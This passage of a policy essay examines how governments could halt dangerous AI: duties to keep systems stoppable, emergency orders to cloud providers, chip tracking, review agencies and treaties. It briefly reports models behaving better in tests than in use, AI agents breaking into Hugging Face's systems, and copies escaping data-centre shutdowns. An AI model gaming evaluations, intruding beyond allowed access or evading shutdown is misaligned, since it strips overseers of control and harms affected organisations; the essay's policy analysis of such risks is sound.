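The value of a licence also depends on the tests behind it. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a model may behave better in a test than in use, and that testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testing also needs staff. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates frontier models, has about 30 people, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs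 an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

### A duty to be stoppable

Perez would require each company that controls part of an AI system to maintain the ability to halt that part and to do so when ordered. The regulator could then decide on a halt and leave the company to carry it out.

For the furniture maker's payment agent, the model's developer would have to be able to stop answering the agent's requests, and the cloud provider would have to be able to stop the program that sends the payments. Before the agent went into service, the companies would agree on a plan for what each had to do.

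As Perez points out, existing law can move the duty to act to a company that is less able to stop the system. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that sells a high-risk system under its own name, or substantially modifies it, takes over the legal duties of the system's provider. The original developer is then no longer the provider of that system, even though it may still be running the model.

Perez would also give the agency overseeing an AI system emergency power over infrastructure. To prevent serious and imminent harm, the agency could order cloud providers, model-hosting services and operators of the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity. The order would have to give reasons and limit disruption to other customers. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and the companies affected could get a prompt review.

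The Conficker computer worm shows why he doesn't want to rely on volunteers. It began spreading in November 2008, and containing it took antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do."

Adding switches also creates more ways to misuse them. An attacker who could impersonate a regulator could shut down a hospital's system, so Perez wants a way to verify both the sender and the sender's authority. The agent must not be able to decide whether a valid order applies. Companies would also need to test their switches regularly, as American agencies do with their plan for clearing the airspace. This would be expensive, and none of these measures would stop a downloaded model running on someone's own computer.

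Governments may not want every system to be stoppable. Under a US national security memorandum of June 2026, agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A supplier could probably keep an off switch for such a system only if using it required the government's approval.

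Perez expects that some attempts to stop AI will fail anyway. He would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. The law would also delay some irreversible actions, for example by holding an AI agent's bank transfer before it settles.

### Registering data centres and tracking chips

In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues examined five plans for halting dangerous AI, including two of their own, and rated the readiness of the technology each would need. "High" means there is no technological obstacle, "medium" means the technology needs significant effort before practical use, and "low" means there is no working prototype. The last column of the table applies their measures to an emergency halt.

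| Measure | Readiness in July 2025 | How it would help with a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High | Officials would know who has large numbers of chips |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High | Inspectors could check the records against the machines |
| Move AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium | An order would have fewer sites to reach |
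| Decide which data centres need monitoring | Medium | Operators would know whether the rules apply to them |
| Restrict the open release of high-risk models | High | Fewer copies would be outside the developer's control |
| Protect model weights from theft | Medium | Closing the developer's service would be more likely to stop the model |
| Build models that run only on particular hardware | Low | A stolen copy would be hard to use elsewhere |

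All five plans need substantial control over computing power, through chip tracking, data-centre monitoring or limits on manufacturing. Barnett and colleagues consider it essential that most of the plans also limit access to models, by securing the weights and restricting open release. Most of the plans depend on some technology that the researchers rate as low.

The ratings mainly cover technology, not politics. Restricting open release gets a high rating because a government mainly needs to forbid open release, but an American ban would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but reply that controlling dangerous AI after its release would take far more intrusive measures, if it were possible at all.

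### Abuse, concentration and flight

The June order showed how a power to halt AI can look like a weapon against one company. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the defense secretary publicly celebrated the order. Rasser reports that a senior Pentagon official had earlier called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". None of this proves retaliation, but a company may stop disagreeing with officials if it believes that disagreement puts its models at risk.

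Londono (2026) makes a related objection in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, arguing that the government's power to punish AI companies has so few clear limits that it endangers constitutionally protected expression.

A general rule gives some protection against favoritism. The FAA's order grounded every 737 MAX in the United States, including those of airlines that officials may have favored. The Commerce Department's letter named only two models, both from one company. A published definition of the covered models would have made it easier to see whether the government was treating competitors alike.

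A halt can also take away a useful tool. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that the June order hurt people who defend computer systems, because they use models like Fable every day to find and fix flaws.

Gathering chips into a few registered data centres would give inspectors fewer sites to visit, but an attack, a fire or a mistaken shutdown at one of them could interrupt thousands of businesses that had nothing to do with the dangerous model. Governments could require spare capacity elsewhere, although each extra site would also need inspecting.

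Concentration can be political as well as physical. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best in an industry with few companies, so a regulator could come to prefer a concentrated industry.

A halt in one country may also send users elsewhere. Rasser argues that each unpredictable interruption pushes businesses and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and not far behind. CEPA adds that many of those models have weaker safeguards. Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems, according to Just Security. After the order, a French presidential candidate warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight." A government that uses a chokepoint gives everyone affected a reason to find a way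 around it, as Germany tried to do with Britain's telegraph cables.

### Standards, review and smaller steps

Rasser accepts many of these concerns and argues that a proper statute would reduce them. Congress would create an independent agency to review frontier models for up to 30 days before release, largely alongside the tests developers already do. Some people fear that industry would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that in June a private report from Amazon, a competitor of Anthropic's, set off a worldwide shutdown with no independent check. He would give the agency's leaders fixed terms and fund it with public money instead of industry fees.

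The agency would also have options short of a shutdown:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | Repair it and monitor the model |
| A moderate increase in the risk of misuse | Narrow access, set conditions and keep more detailed records |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Restrict access temporarily and require repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | Issue an emergency order and begin a classified review |

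In June, Anthropic's account of the danger matched the first row, and the administration's was closer to the last. The scale would not have settled that dispute, but the agency would have had to obtain independent validation and publish a decision. Critics doubt that anyone can assess a frontier model in the 72 hours Rasser allows for an emergency review. He replies that the agency would be checking one specific claim about a model it had already tested.

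These safeguards would also make it harder for the government to act in an emergency. Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government throughout, the reverse of an aircraft grounding, and restrictions would lapse if the government missed its deadlines. He also describes the temporary order as coming after the 72-hour review. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over three days in July, so a review of that length could have ended after most of the damage was done. A statute could let the government issue the order before the review, as American nuclear law does, but companies would then have less protection against a mistaken or malicious order.

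### Agreements between states

International agreements could make it harder to escape a halt by moving abroad. Rasser proposes that allies first recognise each other's security evaluations, then adopt common tests and, much later, align export controls. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny chips to adversaries and coordinate safety rules.

The American ban on foreign DC-10s broke a treaty on recognising certificates, which suggests some caution about mutual recognition. If an AI treaty used similar terms, one government might find it harder to halt a model that its allies had approved. The treaty would need an emergency exception and a quick way to resolve disagreements. It also wouldn't bind countries outside it, so an alliance without China would leave Chinese models running.

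### Can a government wait for an emergency?

Aviation regulators acquired their powers slowly. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and Congress first provided for federal aircraft certificates in 1926. The emergency powers used to ground the DC-10 came from a 1958 law. Nuclear regulators had an easier start, because the 1954 law that opened nuclear power to private companies also required them to have licences. With AI, the government would have to require licences for systems already running without them, which it never had to do with private power reactors.

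Governments could create some of the missing legal powers much faster. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration about ten weeks after the attacks of September 2001. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement within about a day of hearing Amazon's concerns, although the legal basis for the requirement was doubtful. But Japan took more than two years after the Fukushima accident to bring new reactor safety standards into force. Most of its reactors were off by then, whereas AI models would keep running while legislators debated new powers.

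Practical arrangements are harder to improvise. Anthropic would give developers six months to engage an outside evaluator and acknowledges that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet. Companies also have to write a shutdown plan before they can rehearse it. Barnett and colleagues want international chip tracking to begin soon because delay will make it harder. If tracking started late, officials would have to trace millions of chips through resales and moves between data centres. Once a developer had published a model, no later law could recover every copy.

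Acting early also carries a risk. Amodei warns that rules written before anyone understands a danger can take up most of a company's compliance work and still miss the real problem. That is a good reason to keep technical thresholds easy to change, and Anthropic suggests reviewing at least once a year which developers the rules cover. The risk is a weaker reason to delay deciding who can issue an emergency order or requiring companies to test their own shutdown procedures.

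Barnett and colleagues include a plan for governments that act only after AI has caused substantial harm. It starts with an emergency shutdown, which they consider relatively straightforward if the dangerous system is running only in data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, finding every copy may be impossible. The last resorts they suggest studying include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. They do not know whether either would work.
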